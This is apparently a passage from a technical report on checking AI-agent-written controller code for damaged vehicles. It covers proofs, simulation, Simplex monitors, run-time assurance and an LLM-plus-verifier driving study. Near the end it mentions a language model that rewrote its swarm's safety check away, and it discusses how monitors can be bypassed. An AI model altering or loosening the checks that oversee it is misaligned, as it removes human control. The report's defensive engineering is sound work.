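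As the reaction wheels reached their limit, Hitomi switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. JAXA had uploaded new thruster settings on 28 February, after the satellite extended a long boom that changed its mass distribution. The settings included a table of 24 numbers, six of which had the wrong sign. One software tool had produced negative values that had to be made positive for the next tool. The operator was doing this job for the first time, and the tools had no manual.

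For rotation in the negative direction, the table gave negative firing times to the thrusters that should have fired and zero to the others. To save fuel, the software then subtracted the smallest firing time from all of them, which hid the error by turning the negative times into zeros and the zeros into positive times. The opposite thrusters fired, and the satellite spun faster until its solar panels and boom broke off, about half an hour after the switch to thrusters.

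The company that prepared the settings had a simulator for checking them. One operator asked another to run it but didn't explain that the new settings needed checking, and nobody verified them. JAXA ordered the upload without noticing that the check had been skipped. JAXA's simulations after the accident reproduced the accelerating spin, so the check would probably have exposed the error.

The change to the thruster settings on JAXA's Hitomi satellite was only retuning, the mildest kind of software change, and engineers on the ground had days to make it. The error in those settings caused no reported trouble for almost four weeks, until the satellite needed its thrusters to recover from another problem. JAXA's new rule is that operators should normally upload only settings verified before launch, and should test any others on a simulator or something comparable. Code that an agent writes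 after a fault can't have been verified before launch, so it would always need that test.

### From compiling to proof

Checks range from a compiler run to a mathematical proof. The times below are rough guides for a small controller.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling and interface checks | Missing functions, wrong data types, values outside a declared range | A wrong formula with the right types | Seconds |
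| Worst-case timing | Code that could overrun its slot in the control loop | Wrong results delivered on time | Seconds to measure, minutes or more to bound |
| Unit tests | Wrong results for chosen inputs | Inputs nobody chose, conflicts with other code | Seconds |
| Simulation | Instability, broken limits, conflicts with the rest of the autopilot | Physics that the simulator leaves out | Less than a second to minutes per flight |
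| Hardware in the loop | Overruns, memory exhaustion and driver errors on the real computer | The same missing physics | As long as the simulated flight |
| Formal proof | Every violation of a stated property, under stated assumptions | Unstated properties, false assumptions | Under a second for one inequality, hours or more for a large program |

An interface check could have caught all six errors in Hitomi's thruster settings almost instantly, without a simulation. Every number in the table had to be zero or positive, so the check only needed to reject negative entries. But such a check enforces only the rules that someone has written down. If a controller returns an angle in degrees and the autopilot uses radians, the code still compiles because both values are ordinary numbers, but the angle is wrong by a factor of about 57.

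The longest running time measured in tests may be shorter than the longest possible. Guaranteeing a maximum requires analyzing every path through the program, which works only if every loop has a limit. An agent can make this analysis easy by writing such limits into its code. If a calculation repeats at most 20 times and each repetition takes at most 0.1 milliseconds, it finishes within 2 milliseconds, which fits the 2.5-millisecond cycle of a fast autopilot. The controller then needs a sensible command to use when 20 repetitions don't give a good enough answer.

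A few unit tests would catch several of the mistakes described earlier. For the one-axis vehicle's controller, the command should be zero at zero tilt, negative at a tilt of 0.1, and exactly -1 at a tilt of 10. If the sensor reading is NaN, the command should still be a number within the limits. The test at a tilt of 0.1 catches a missing minus sign, and the NaN test catches the faulty clamp. Unit tests like these can't show whether k = 3 is the right gain, because that depends on the vehicle.

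Simulation tests the controller together with a model of the vehicle. The runs should include difficult starting states, because the vehicle will probably be tilted and moving when the new controller takes over. A controller that works from a starting tilt of 0.05 may fail from 0.4.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the new code runs on a real flight computer while a simulator supplies simulated sensor readings and responds to the code's commands. This exposes problems that a desktop simulation can miss, such as code that runs too slowly on the flight processor or runs out of memory. The test runs in real time, so finding an error that appears after an hour takes an hour. It also needs a computer that isn't flying the vehicle. Some spacecraft carry a spare, but a small drone usually has only one computer.

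### What a thousand clean simulations show

Suppose a new controller succeeds in n independent simulated recoveries. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 - p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

If the rewritten code completes a thousand simulations without a failure, its failure rate is at most 0.3%, at 95% confidence, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. If one of the thousand fails, the limit rises to about 0.47%.

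For large airliners, regulators expect a catastrophic failure to be extremely improbable, which usually means no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. To show this through flight testing alone, an operator would need three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

Comparing the failure rate per repair directly with the airliner target per flight hour overstates the risk, because the agent's code matters only after a fault. Suppose a fault that needs new code occurs once in 10,000 flight hours. If 0.3% of repairs fail, there will be three losses in ten million hours, which is 300 times the airliner target of one in a billion. Showing that repairs meet the target would take 300,000 simulations without a failure. At a tenth of a second each, they would take about eight hours on one processor or five minutes on a hundred.

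The accuracy of the simulation is a bigger obstacle than computing power. The calculation assumes that the simulated vehicle behaves like the real one, and running more simulations doesn't test that assumption. If the diagnosis is wrong 1% of the time, and a wrong diagnosis always leads to a failed repair, at least 1% of repairs will fail however many simulations the agent runs. After a certain point, the agent would do better to spend its time on the diagnosis.

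The formula also assumes that the agent chose the controller before running the test. A controller that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials. If the agent writes and tests 20 such controllers, the chance that at least one passes by luck is about 63%. The agent should use one set of simulations to choose a controller and a fresh set to judge it. If the chosen controller fails, the next candidate needs another fresh set.

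### Stability and safety certificates

Simulations sample some of the possible situations. A certificate is a mathematical argument that covers all of them at once.

A Lyapunov certificate, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, shows that a vehicle returns to its desired state. It uses a quantity V that works like the height of a ball in a bowl. V is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else, and the controller must make it fall whenever it isn't zero. For the one-axis vehicle, V = z² is a suitable choice. With u = -k·z and no delay, its rate of change is

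dV/dt = 2z · dz/dt = 2(2 - g·k)·z²

This is negative for every nonzero z if g·k is greater than 2. Once the tilt exceeds 1/k, the command stays at its limit and the formula no longer applies, but the full command still pushes the vehicle back as long as the tilt is below g/2. The certificate therefore covers every starting tilt in the recoverable set.

For this vehicle, the result only confirms what was already clear from the original equation. The method is more useful when a dozen quantities affect each other and nobody can solve the equations. Finding a suitable V is the difficult part, but once an agent has found one, a much simpler program can often check it.

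A barrier certificate shows that the vehicle never leaves a permitted region. If the tilt has to stay below a limit c, the remaining margin can be written as h = c² - z², which is positive inside the region and zero at its edge. The controller must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ -α·h

for some positive number α. The margin may shrink, but the smaller it gets, the more slowly it may shrink, so it never falls below zero. At the edge, where h is zero, the inequality requires the vehicle to stop or move inwards.

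With k = 3 and a limit of 0.8, the healthy vehicle passes. At a tilt of 0.8, the controller gives the full command and the tilt changes at 1.6 - 2 = -0.4 per second, so the vehicle moves inwards. After half the actuators stop, the tilt changes at 1.6 - 1 = +0.6 per second, so the vehicle moves outwards. The algebra in the original proof is still correct, but the proof assumed that g was 2, and g is now 1.

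Other wrong assumptions have the same effect. For the damaged vehicle, k = 6 passes a Lyapunov check that leaves out the delay, but with a delay of 0.3 seconds this gain causes growing swings. A certificate that assumes an accurate tilt sensor shows that the healthy vehicle returns to level with k = 3, but if the sensor reads 0.1 too high, the vehicle settles at a tilt of -0.15. A fault casts doubt on the plant model, so a certificate computed just after a fault deserves less trust than the same certificate computed before launch.

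### Checking a range of possible plants

The agent can reduce this problem by checking its controller on every plant that fits the evidence. Suppose the diagnosis puts g between 0.8 and 1.2, and the delay is 0.3 seconds. As shown earlier, the vehicle is then stable for small deviations if g·k is between 2 and about 4.04. This means k must be above 2.5 for the weakest plant (g = 0.8) and below about 3.37 for the strongest (g = 1.2), so a gain of 3 works for both. Checking these two plants is enough because the stable values of g·k form one continuous range, so a gain that works for both also works for every plant in between.

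If the diagnosis only narrows g to between 0.6 and 1.4, the weakest plant needs k above 3.33 and the strongest needs k below 2.89. No fixed gain meets both conditions, so the agent has to measure g more precisely or design a different kind of controller before it changes anything.

Small uncertainties can together rule out every workable gain. If an uncertainty of a tenth of a second means the delay might be as long as 0.4 seconds, the upper limit on g·k falls to about 2.76. Even with g between 0.8 and 1.2, k would then have to be both above 2.5 and below 2.3, which is impossible.

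Allowing for a range of plants also reduces performance. The earlier rule kept the deviation below 0.4·g, which is 0.4 when g is 1. If g might be as low as 0.8, the limit has to be 0.32, so the vehicle must fly more gently than it may need to.

Computing time grows quickly when checking only the ends of each unknown's range isn't enough. Testing ten values for each of five unknowns means 100,000 combinations, which take nearly three hours at a tenth of a second each. Ten unknowns give ten billion combinations, which would take more than 30 years. Random sampling avoids this growth, and the 3/n rule holds for any number of unknowns, but it can miss a small dangerous region. If a controller fails on one plant in a thousand, 1,000 random samples have a 37% chance of missing the problem.

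Checking the rewritten code against a range of possible faults does not help if the real fault is outside that range. An agent that attributes the fault to weak actuators may check every value of the actuator gain g between 0 and 2, but no value of g describes a tilt sensor that reads 0.1 too high.

### Machine-checked proofs of software

A certificate covers a formula, but the formula has to run as a program. Proving properties of real programs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with automatically generated inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*,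 2026).

According to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report by РБК-Украина, Claude turned the existing tests into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs that 239 entry points in the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it could repair the code and prove the new version correct. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which ordinary testing is unlikely to reach.

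Having a model write proofs and a separate program check them suits an agent that sometimes makes mistakes. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense in a proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can examine once and reuse. A vehicle could carry such a checker and accept code from a model its engineers don't fully trust, provided the specification covers the requirements that matter.

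The proofs for the 123 libraries cover only the stated properties, inputs and assumptions, and this limit is the main difficulty for a vehicle. A controller can be memory-safe and still tip the vehicle over because of a missing minus sign. The proofs also apply only to single-threaded programs on RISC-V processors in a modelled version of Linux. An autopilot runs many tasks at once and must meet deadlines, so a proof for it would need to cover how the tasks interact and how long they take.

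Proofs of modest properties would be valuable. An agent could prove that its controller never divides by zero, never outputs NaN, always keeps its command between -1 and 1 and never repeats a loop more than 20 times. These properties do not depend on the damage, so engineers could specify them before launch. The proofs would not show that the controller stabilises the vehicle, because that depends on how the damaged vehicle responds to commands.

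A proof about a program also doesn't cover the software and hardware the program runs on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes tested a verified version of the compression library zlib with generated inputs and found a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the system used for the proof. Anthropic and Theorem worked on compiled code, so they didn't have to trust the compiler, but they still relied on a model of the processor and operating system. A hardware fault may have damaged the vehicle's processor, in which case such a model might no longer match it.

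Another Anthropic experiment measured how much a written specification helps. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes 21 known logic bugs, in which a program broke a rule it was supposed to follow. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the faulty code, sometimes with the rule and sometimes without it.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
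|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Testing with generated inputs, guided by the model | 0 | 1 |

The model may have memorized some of these bugs from its training data, so the totals probably overstate its ability. But memorization doesn't easily explain the difference between the columns, because both columns show results for the same model on the same bugs. A newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found 15 bugs by code review without the rule, so models are also getting better at inferring what a program should do.

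Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that someone has to write the specification before an AI system can verify a program against it, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. Verification would often be harder for an agent on a damaged vehicle, because some of the written rules no longer apply.

### Verified skills and agents

Some systems use failed checks to improve what an agent writes. *VASO* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to robot skills, which are reusable instructions for tasks such as driving to a doorway or flying in a square. The paper tests the method on a wheeled robot and a quadcopter running PX4.

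A language model writes each skill with a logical rule that describes its goal, a template for plans, and definitions that connect the robot's data to terms such as "stop" and "obstacle observed". Software checks that the rule doesn't contradict the general safety rules. A second language model then uses the skill to write a plan, and a program called a model checker tests the plan by searching every possible sequence of states for a violation. If the checker finds a violation, it returns the sequence that leads to it, and the first model uses that sequence to revise the skill. For example, the safety rules required a wheeled robot to stop after seeing a person, and a drone to stay below 10 metres and fly no faster than 1 metre per second.

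The evaluation used 11 specifications and 400 plans. Compliance with the specifications reached 97.2%, with fewer than 100 training examples and less than 20 minutes of optimisation per skill. The robot still completed a high proportion of its tasks with the improved skills, so the gain in safety did not come from doing nothing. The model checker detects the remaining violations, so a vehicle could refuse to run those plans.

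The definitions are the weakest part of the method. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model writes them, nobody verifies them, and an error in them can invalidate the guarantee. A hardware fault could create such an error without changing any code. If "stop" means that the software has commanded a speed of zero, a robot with a broken brake can satisfy the rule while rolling into someone. The method also relies on a working controller to carry out the high-level plans it checks.

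*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) obtains a stronger guarantee by handling the language model's failures. A planning model writes a program in which every call to a language model has a contract, a precise condition that the output must meet. The program checks each output and calls the model again if the output breaks the contract. After repeated failures, it uses a fallback that a verifier has already proved to meet the contract. The guarantee therefore holds for every valid input, even if later training changes the language model.

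The system had no contract violations on tasks in program verification, mathematics and customer service. It also performed better than systems without the guarantee. On one set of program verification problems, it succeeded 97.0% of the time, compared with 86.9% for the best alternative. The researchers did not test it on vehicles.

For the one-axis vehicle, a contract could require g·k to stay between 2 and 4.04 for every value of g that fits the diagnosis. If g is between 0.8 and 1.2, the model can search for a gain that gives a faster recovery, with k = 3 as the proven fallback. If g is between 0.6 and 1.4, no fixed gain meets the contract, so none can serve as a proven fallback. Unlike a customer service program, which can always decline a request, a damaged aircraft may have no command that is certain to be safe.

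### Letting a validator decide

In the process-plant experiments described earlier, the language model's plans took effect only after passing a simulator test and a check against fixed rules. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes an earlier version of this framework, calling the simulator a digital twin and the rule-based check a validator. If the model runs out of attempts, a conservative fallback controller or a human operator takes over.

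One study tested an agent's planning on 180 randomly generated diagrams of operating states, with between 4 and 25 states and up to 300 permitted transitions. Each model had to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found a valid route every time, with at most five rounds of feedback. This shows that feedback can correct a model's planning errors, but the diagram defined which routes were valid. In a real plant, a fault might block a transition that the diagram still permits.

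In a second test, the language model directly controlled two heaters in a small laboratory kit and had to hold their average temperature steady despite uneven disturbances. It performed about as well as a PID controller, the standard type in industry, but the retries were critical to this. That is good for a general-purpose model but no reason to replace the PID controller, which is far cheaper and faster. The failures that Vyas and Mercangöz analysed included ignored instructions and rough approximations of the heat-flow equations.

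The 2026 tutorial on the same framework, by Vyas and colleagues, compares two types of validator. A symbolic validator checks a proposal against the plant's structure, for example whether the named pump exists and whether the next state is reachable. This takes almost no time, so the model can have many attempts. But the check can't detect a permitted target that the plant can't physically reach, like the temperature in the earlier cooling example. A simulation-based validator copies the plant's current state into the digital twin and runs it forward. It can check how long the plant would spend in an unsafe condition, whether it would recover in time and whether the recovery would last. Each run takes longer, so the model gets only a few attempts.

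An onboard agent could use both types of verification in sequence. For the one-axis vehicle, a symbolic check would reject a program that commands an actuator the vehicle doesn't have or sets a gain outside its permitted range. Only programs that pass would go on to the slower simulation.

The quality of the feedback matters more when the agent has few attempts. Vyas and colleagues recommend that a rejection specify which limit the proposal broke, by how much and with which actuator. If the agent proposes k = 6 for the damaged one-axis vehicle, a report that g·k is 6 and must be below about 4 gives it the direction and size of the correction, which "unstable" alone does not. They also suggest stopping when the same type of failure keeps recurring, instead of after a fixed number of attempts. The tutorial offers these points as design advice and reports no measurements of their effect.

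The paper also describes when not to use the framework. If simple rules already cover the faults, or conventional reconfiguration is enough, the language model adds cost without much benefit. If the plant needs a reaction within milliseconds, the model is too slow.

A limit on attempts keeps a model from using up the available time on failed fixes, but it makes a fallback essential. In many process plants, the last resort is a shutdown procedure that engineers have designed and tested in advance. The one-axis vehicle can't fall back on its original controller, because a gain of 1.5 would let the damaged vehicle tip over. Hitomi had a thruster safe mode as its last resort, but nobody had checked it with the new settings. An agent should therefore check its fallback against the damaged vehicle before it starts work on a better controller.

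## Protecting the vehicle while new code is written and tried

An agent may need minutes to diagnose a fault, write a new controller and test it, and the vehicle must be kept safe in the meantime. The vehicle also needs protection when the new controller first takes over, because no test catches every error. The Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s for replacing control software on running machines, can provide protection at both stages.

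### The Simplex architecture

Factories and defence systems often kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop the whole operation. To protect against failures, they usually ran the same program on several computers and used the majority's output. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) pointed out that voting makes upgrades harder. If only a minority of the computers gets the new program, the others outvote it and the upgrade has no effect, but if a majority gets it and it has a bug, the system fails.

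Simplex instead uses two different controllers and a monitor that chooses between them:

1. An untrusted controller normally runs the vehicle. It can be as complicated as its authors like, and nobody has to prove it correct. On a damaged vehicle, this would be the agent's new code.
2. A trusted fallback controller stands ready. It may perform worse, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify.
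3. In every control cycle, the monitor predicts what would happen if the untrusted controller stayed in charge for one more cycle and the fallback then took over.
4. If the vehicle would stay safe, the monitor passes the untrusted controller's command to the actuators. Otherwise it switches to the fallback.

According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), a vehicle that starts in the recoverable set never leaves it under this rule. Simplex designers define that set as the states from which the chosen fallback can recover the vehicle, so it can be smaller than the set from which recovery is physically possible. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds that the monitor can return control to the untrusted controller once the vehicle is safe and stable.

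Suppose the one-axis vehicle has lost half its actuators, its fallback is u = -3z, and the monitor checks the vehicle every 0.1 seconds. A sign error makes the agent's controller give the full command in the wrong direction. At a tilt of 0.3, another 0.1 seconds of this would take the vehicle to 0.48, which is below the limit of 0.5, so the monitor leaves the agent's controller running. At a tilt of 0.35, the vehicle would reach 0.54, so the monitor switches to the fallback.

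A check that takes less computation is to switch at a fixed margin inside the limit, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes as common. The margin is the furthest the vehicle can move in one monitor cycle. Near a tilt of 0.5, the damaged vehicle can move outwards at up to 2 per second. A monitor that runs 400 times a second needs a margin of 0.005, while one that runs 20 times a second needs 0.1, which is a fifth of the recoverable set.

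The monitor doesn't have to judge whether a command is good. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle of "using simplicity to control complexity" with a sorting example. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order and contains the same items. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. Sha's aviation example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a simpler secondary one based on control laws from the Boeing 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

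The original demonstration closely resembled an agent writing code in service. Sha and colleagues built a computer-controlled inverted pendulum, which falls over without constant correction, and invited audience members to rewrite its controller while it ran, inserting any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the control but never degrade it. However, the pendulum had no hardware fault, unlike the vehicles considered in this report.

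Vehicles without this structure might be able to add it later. Bradley's *CAREER* describes a tool that interrupts a drone autopilot's running control task and inserts a safe controller. The drone responded better under destabilising conditions, but the project summary gives no figures.

### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aerospace engineers use the broader term run-time assurance for systems that check an untrusted controller in operation and override it when necessary. The untrusted controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less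 than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The system that protects the vehicle while new code is written and tried has to act before the vehicle breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver or program can stop it in time.

Run-time assurance is attractive for agent-written code because its safety proof doesn't depend on the untrusted controller, so engineers don't have to repeat the proof when that controller changes. Hobbs and colleagues caution that run-time assurance adds to confidence in the main controller and does not replace it.

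The standards organisation ASTM, in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe at the design stage. In their paper *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, some of whom helped write this edition, explain the reasoning behind it. The monitor and the recovery functions must meet the same level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. One stated goal is to let manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the certificate.

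After a fault, the most important part of the standard is its coverage rule. At every operating point, the aircraft must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must add it or forbid operation at that point. Engineers can apply this rule to speeds and altitudes before the flight, but a damaged aircraft may already be at a point that nobody covered, where forbidding operation doesn't help.

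### Changing a command as little as possible

Switching to a fallback discards everything the untrusted controller is doing, including the parts that work. A command filter intervenes less, passing safe commands unchanged and replacing an unsafe one with the nearest safe command.

The barrier condition from the previous section gives such a filter for the one-axis vehicle. Suppose half the actuators have stopped, so g = 1, and the tilt has to stay below 0.4. With α = 2 and a positive tilt, the condition becomes

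u ≤ 0.16/z - 3z

| Tilt | Highest command allowed | Result if the controller asks for +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 (no restriction) | +0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| 0.3 | -0.37 | -0.37 |
| 0.4 | -0.80 | -0.80 |

The filter hardly interferes when the vehicle is near level and becomes stricter as the tilt grows. At the tilt limit, it allows only commands strong enough to stop the vehicle from tipping further.

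A filter can also hide a bad controller. If the agent leaves out the minus sign and writes u = 3z, the filter stops the vehicle from tipping over, but the vehicle leans steadily towards 0.4 and stays there. An agent that checks only whether a limit was broken would count this as a success. The log should therefore record how often the filter changed a command and by how much.

### How long the agent has

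Without a suitable fallback, the agent has only as long as the vehicle stays in the recoverable set. When half the one-axis vehicle's actuators stop, the limit of that set falls from 1 to 0.5. Suppose the tilt is 0.05 at that moment, and ignore delay. If the deviation grows at a rate of r·z, it reaches 0.5 after

t = ln(0.5/0.05)/r = ln(10)/r

With no control, r is 2 and the agent has 1.15 seconds. If the old controller keeps running with k = 1.5, r is 0.5 and the agent has 4.6 seconds. The old controller is worth keeping on, even though it is unsuitable, because it quadruples the time available.

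Language models have taken most or all of that time to give a single answer. In the experiments described earlier, response times ranged from 2.5 seconds for a single decision to almost a minute for a full recovery plan. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a study of driving, measured median response times of 4.4 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, 4.7 for Claude Opus 5 and 8.9 for Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model that ran on a local graphics card. An answer after 4.4 seconds would leave about 0.2 seconds before the one-axis vehicle reached the point of no return. The models in that study only had to choose a manoeuvre from a list, whereas a repair requires diagnosis, new code and tests.

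Starting closer to level gains little time because the tilt grows exponentially. With the old controller running, halving the initial tilt adds only 1.4 seconds. To gain ten minutes, the vehicle would have to start with a tilt of about 10⁻¹³⁰. That is far smaller than any sensor could measure, and any gust would tilt the vehicle more.

A fallback that suits the damaged vehicle removes this deadline. Suppose u = -3z takes over one second after the fault, when the tilt has reached 0.08. The tilt then halves every 0.7 seconds, and the agent can work for as long as the battery lasts, including trying to improve on the fallback. A steady gust that pushes at 0.2 per second would hold the vehicle at a tilt of 0.2 with k = 3, but at only 0.1 with k = 4. On a fast vehicle, then, the agent can improve control once the fallback has stabilized the vehicle, but it can't write new code fast enough to stabilize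 the vehicle itself.

An agent has more time when the vehicle's deviation grows slowly. If the vehicle can tolerate a tenfold growth in deviation, which takes about 3.3 doublings, an agent can work for ten minutes without a suitable fallback as long as each doubling takes at least three minutes. A rover parked on flat ground has no such deadline. The Hitomi satellite's six-hour drift would also have given an onboard agent time to write and test a correction, if it had recognised the problem.

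### When the fallback assumes healthy hardware

So far we have assumed that the monitor uses the right value of g and that the fallback has a suitable gain. Engineers normally prove both of these before launch, but the proofs are for a healthy vehicle, so a single hardware fault can invalidate both.

A monitor designed for the healthy one-axis vehicle switches when the tilt is just below 1, which is too late once half the actuators have stopped. A fallback with the original gain of 1.5 no longer works. A command filter with g = 2 and a limit of 0.8 has the same problem. At a tilt of 0.4, it allows a command of up to +0.2, which would take the damaged vehicle past 0.5 in less than a tenth of a second.

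*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) acknowledges this weakness in the original design and addresses it with a fallback for a family of physical faults. A monitor continuously estimates the mismatch between the vehicle's motion and a model. It switches to the fallback if the mismatch is too large for a healthy vehicle, or if the vehicle is about to leave its safe region. The fallback then adapts to cancel most of the mismatch.

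The proof shows that the damaged vehicle stays within a known distance of an ideal, undamaged model. The designers shrink the safe region by that distance, so even the worst fault the proof covers can't push the vehicle over the real limit. The monitor detected the fault within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of 5,000 simulations of an aircraft's pitching motion. It missed a fault that made the aircraft vibrate rapidly, because it smooths its estimate. According to the paper, the check on the safe region still catches such faults, but recovery takes much longer.

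The mismatch estimate could also help an agent tell whether trouble comes from the new code or from further damage. In one simulation, a software fault made the main controller produce random commands, but the estimate stayed normal because it depends on how the vehicle responds to commands, whatever those commands are.

RSimplex has strict assumptions, though. Engineers must know in advance how large the faults can be, the faults must not follow each other too quickly, and the sensors and actuators must not fail. The proof therefore does not cover a failed motor, the example that most discussions of damaged drones start with. RSimplex's example of physical damage is a cart whose wheels develop more friction.

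Covering a wider family of faults also reduces performance. To cover any value of g from 2 down to 0.5, the one-axis vehicle's fallback needs k above 4, and the monitor has to switch to it at a tilt of 0.25. The healthy vehicle could recover from a tilt of almost 1, but the same limit would apply to it. If the family is too wide, no safe region remains. Wang and colleagues enlarge the region by preparing several fallbacks and choosing one that works from the vehicle's current state, but engineers then have more controllers to verify.

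Another solution is to recompute the recoverable set after the fault. For the one-axis vehicle, the monitor can estimate g and set the limit at g/2. This avoids restricting the healthy vehicle, but safety then depends on the diagnosis. If the true g is 0.8 and the monitor estimates 1.2, it sets the limit at 0.6 when it should be 0.4. Using the lowest value of g consistent with the evidence avoids this mistake but makes the limit tighter. Wang and colleagues left adjusting the safe region during operation to future work. Since then, the *RAYA* drone described earlier has flown with a learned estimate of its recoverable states, though in only five flights.

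Recomputing the set is easy here because the vehicle has one changing quantity and one unknown. A real aircraft has a dozen or more quantities that affect each other, so the calculation may take longer than the time available after a fault.

Engineers can also use a fallback that has not been proven safe in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, by Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), checks during operation replace that proof, so the fallback can be a neural network or another controller that is hard to verify. In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, the architecture provably prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. Such checks would let a damaged vehicle use a fallback that nobody prepared for the fault, perhaps one the agent wrote earlier. But a check that predicts motion needs a model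 of the vehicle, so an unsafe plan can pass if the estimate of the damage is wrong.

The simplest protection is a wider margin. If the healthy one-axis vehicle always switches to the fallback with k = 3 at a tilt of 0.4, the fallback can still save it when half the actuators fail. However, the vehicle will also switch many times when nothing is wrong, interrupting its task each time.

A faulty sensor undermines all of these methods. If the tilt sensor reads 0.1 too low, a monitor set to switch at 0.45 does not switch until the actual tilt is 0.55. A margin helps only if engineers can limit the size of the error. Otherwise, the monitor needs a sensor that does not share the fault.

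### A language model behind a rule-based verifier

*AutoAgent0*, from October 2026, puts a language model inside a structure much like Simplex. An ordinary driving model proposes paths for a simulated car, and a verifier with fixed rules scores each path for collisions, staying on the road and progress. If every path fails, a language model that can also read images chooses from 15 prepared manoeuvres, such as creeping forward, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. Conventional software works out the details of the manoeuvre, and the verifier checks the result. If it rejects the manoeuvre, the language model receives the reasons and chooses again, up to three times in all, and the car brakes if nothing passes.

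The researchers tested the system on 200 routes with hazards such as animals, blocked lanes and misleading images. They added its parts one at a time:

| System | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the verifier, braking if every path fails | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With improved obstacle detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery planning by Claude Opus 5 as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

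The verifier prevented most collisions, but it slightly reduced the number of successful routes because a car that only brakes can get stuck. The language model got many of the stuck cars moving again, but with almost three times as many collisions as braking alone. Picking manoeuvres at random did worse than the model, succeeding on 73.0% of routes with 0.210 collisions per route. Telling the model why its attempts were rejected helped, since success fell to 77.3% when it had the same number of attempts but no reasons.

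Making the verifier stricter reduces collisions but causes more timeouts. On a sample of 34 routes, the normal setting produced 0.059 collisions per route and two timeouts. The strictest setting eliminated collisions but led to 12 timeouts, more than a third of the routes. A protective shield that stops a robot improves its safety score in much the same way.

The failures came partly from the language model misreading the scene. In one example, Qwen3.5-9B kept misjudging how a blocking vehicle was moving and where the road was clear. It switched between creeping and swerving, hit something and ran out of time. GPT-6 Astra also misjudged the vehicle's motion at first, but it braked and waited, then corrected itself and drove around it. On narrow roads, the system often avoided a collision only by stopping, because none of the prepared manoeuvres fitted.

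The verifier has gaps as well. It relies on detected obstacles and predicted movements, which can be wrong. In the main configuration, it checks only the end of a path against the map, so the car could leave the road along the way. The emergency braking doesn't have to pass the verifier and, unlike the fallback in Simplex, hasn't been proven to keep the car safe.

Timing is the most serious limitation. The simulator stopped while the language model chose a manoeuvre, so the results do not show whether the car would have stayed safe during that time. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 60 metres in 4.4 seconds. *AutoAgent0* recommends separate low-level safety controls that keep running while the model answers.

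None of the cars had a hardware fault, and the language model wrote no control code. The verifier assumes that the car can slow down by up to 4 metres per second every second, which would stop it from 50 kilometres per hour in about 24 metres. If a fault halved the braking force, the car would need about 48 metres, and the verifier could approve a path that ends in a crash.

### Why the agent should not be able to change the monitor

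A fault can make the monitor's limits wrong, but letting the agent correct them is risky because it could loosen them enough for a bad controller to pass, even by accident. The robot swarm described earlier lost its check for stuck robots because the language model could rewrite that part of the program.

Sha lists three conditions for safely using an unverified component. The component's faults must not corrupt the trusted software, the trusted software must always run on time, and it must work correctly despite those faults. On a vehicle, the agent's code therefore needs separate memory and must not be able to overwrite the monitor or the fallback. The monitor and the fallback also need priority on the processor, or an endless loop in the new controller could stop them from running.

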